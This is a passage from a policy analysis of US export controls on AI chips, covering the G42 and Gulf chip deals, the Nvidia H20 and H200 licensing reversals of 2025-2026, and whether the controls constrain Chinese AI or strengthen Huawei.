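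The dispute centered on G42, the Emirates' leading AI company. Members of Congress had long worried about its links to China, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee demanded an intelligence briefing on them, according to the Washington Institute. Microsoft nevertheless announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* explains that supporters of the partnership thought the United States could use its lead in chips to coax countries like the Emirates away from Beijing.

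The second Trump administration accepted that argument. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). A first shipment reached the Emirates in May 2026 (Essaid, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*, 2026). A large data center is hard to hide or move, so the policy's success will depend more on who rents time on the chips than on keeping them in place. Congress has not yet managed to enact controls on those rentals.

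### Washington changes its mind on Nvidia

Kitchen has no known comments from 2025 or 2026 on Nvidia's sales to China, the Diffusion Rule, or DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap and capable model startled Washington in January 2025. Events have nevertheless tested his claim that there is a strong bipartisan consensus on hardware.

The ban on the H20 lasted three months. In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia it could resume shipments, which Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* describes as a quiet reversal. In August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their China sales in return for licenses. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Fortune (2025) that the deal was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime" because political whim now seemed to matter more than the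 effect on Chinese military power.

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue, and in January the administration relaxed the licensing rules to match. The H200 was a much bigger concession than the H20, with a computing score of 15,832, more than six times the H20's and over three times the limit BIS set in 2022. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals, since Washington was letting China buy better chips in the same month that Congress was looking for ways to stop it from renting them.

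Case-by-case approval also assumes that American officials can tell safe Chinese buyers from dangerous ones. Kitchen's 2019 case against Huawei assumed the opposite, that the Chinese state can call on any company. That argument would count against the H200 policy, whatever he thinks of it now. In 2026 the administration also barred Chinese companies outside mainland China from buying advanced American chips, which the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Demystifying America’s Chips War With China* defended as part of a contest over AI leadership. Approved companies in China could therefore buy H200s while Washington was tightening the rules for Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

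The consensus has held up better in Congress than in the executive branch. By November 2026, Bessent and Lutnick were openly disagreeing about how strict the controls should be, and Trump had not taken a side.

### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

Kitchen's claim that the controls constrain China has held up on computing power. In its June 2026 report, AEI estimated Huawei's output at a fraction of the American-led industry's and concluded that Chinese labs lacked enough computing power to serve their models worldwide. Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress a year earlier that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chinese companies also use chips they bought lawfully, smuggled or rent, so Huawei's production understates the computing power available to them by an unknown amount.

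The gap between the models is narrower. Chinese labs are some months behind the leading American ones and are strongest in open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Rafal Rohozinski notes in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, briefly led one open-weight ranking in April 2026. He makes too much of it beating ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are closed products and do not compete in that ranking. Still, Kimi's success is evidence against Kitchen's hope in 2023 that censorship and political fragility would spoil China's data and hold back its models.

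A shortage of compute may even have encouraged the Chinese strategy. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China, constrained largely by the export controls, has concentrated on spreading cheap models that are nearly as good as the best. A lab without enough chips to serve millions of foreign users can publish its model and let them run it on their own hardware, which may well be American. Kitchen had told the subcommittee that open-source AI meant "instant proliferation". He was talking about the spread of dangerous capabilities, but the ease of copying open models also limits what chip controls can do. The controls make it expensive for China to train and operate AI at scale, but have much less effect on how widely other people use Chinese AI.

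### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

The strongest objection to banning chip sales is commercial. ITIF (2025) argues that when American firms leave a market, Chinese firms gain a reason and an opportunity to replace them, and also gain foreign buyers who no longer trust American supply. Nvidia loses money it could have spent on research, and Huawei gains customers. CSIS adds that Chinese-made chips are worse than American ones but "good enough", and compares the current policy to failed efforts twenty years ago to keep high-performance computers from China.

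Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing would have done this anyway. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that Xi Jinping was demanding technological self-reliance before the chip rules (FDD, 2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing tends to restrict foreign firms once Chinese ones have caught up, so an American company that keeps its sales today may lose them later.

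This answers only half of the objection. The Chinese government wanted a domestic industry all along, but Chinese AI companies wanted Nvidia's chips, and the controls pushed many of them toward Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* accepts that the controls "turbocharged" the drive for self-reliance, but doubts that selling the H20 will reverse it, because Beijing no longer intends to rely on American suppliers. If that is right, the sales of 2025 and 2026 bring in revenue and give Chinese labs more compute without keeping China dependent on American technology.

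Whether the chip ban helps Huawei depends on what limits its production. If the limit is demand, each Nvidia chip that Washington blocks is a sale for Huawei, and the critics are right. If it is machinery, extra customers help Huawei little because it already cannot make enough chips for the ones it has. AEI's evidence on SMIC's high costs suggests that machinery is the limit for now. ITIF and CSIS also support the controls on chipmaking equipment, though they criticize the ban on chips. But the two policies depend on each other. Blocking Nvidia's sales has the smallest downside while China cannot replace those chips itself, and every lithography machine that reaches SMIC increases that downside.
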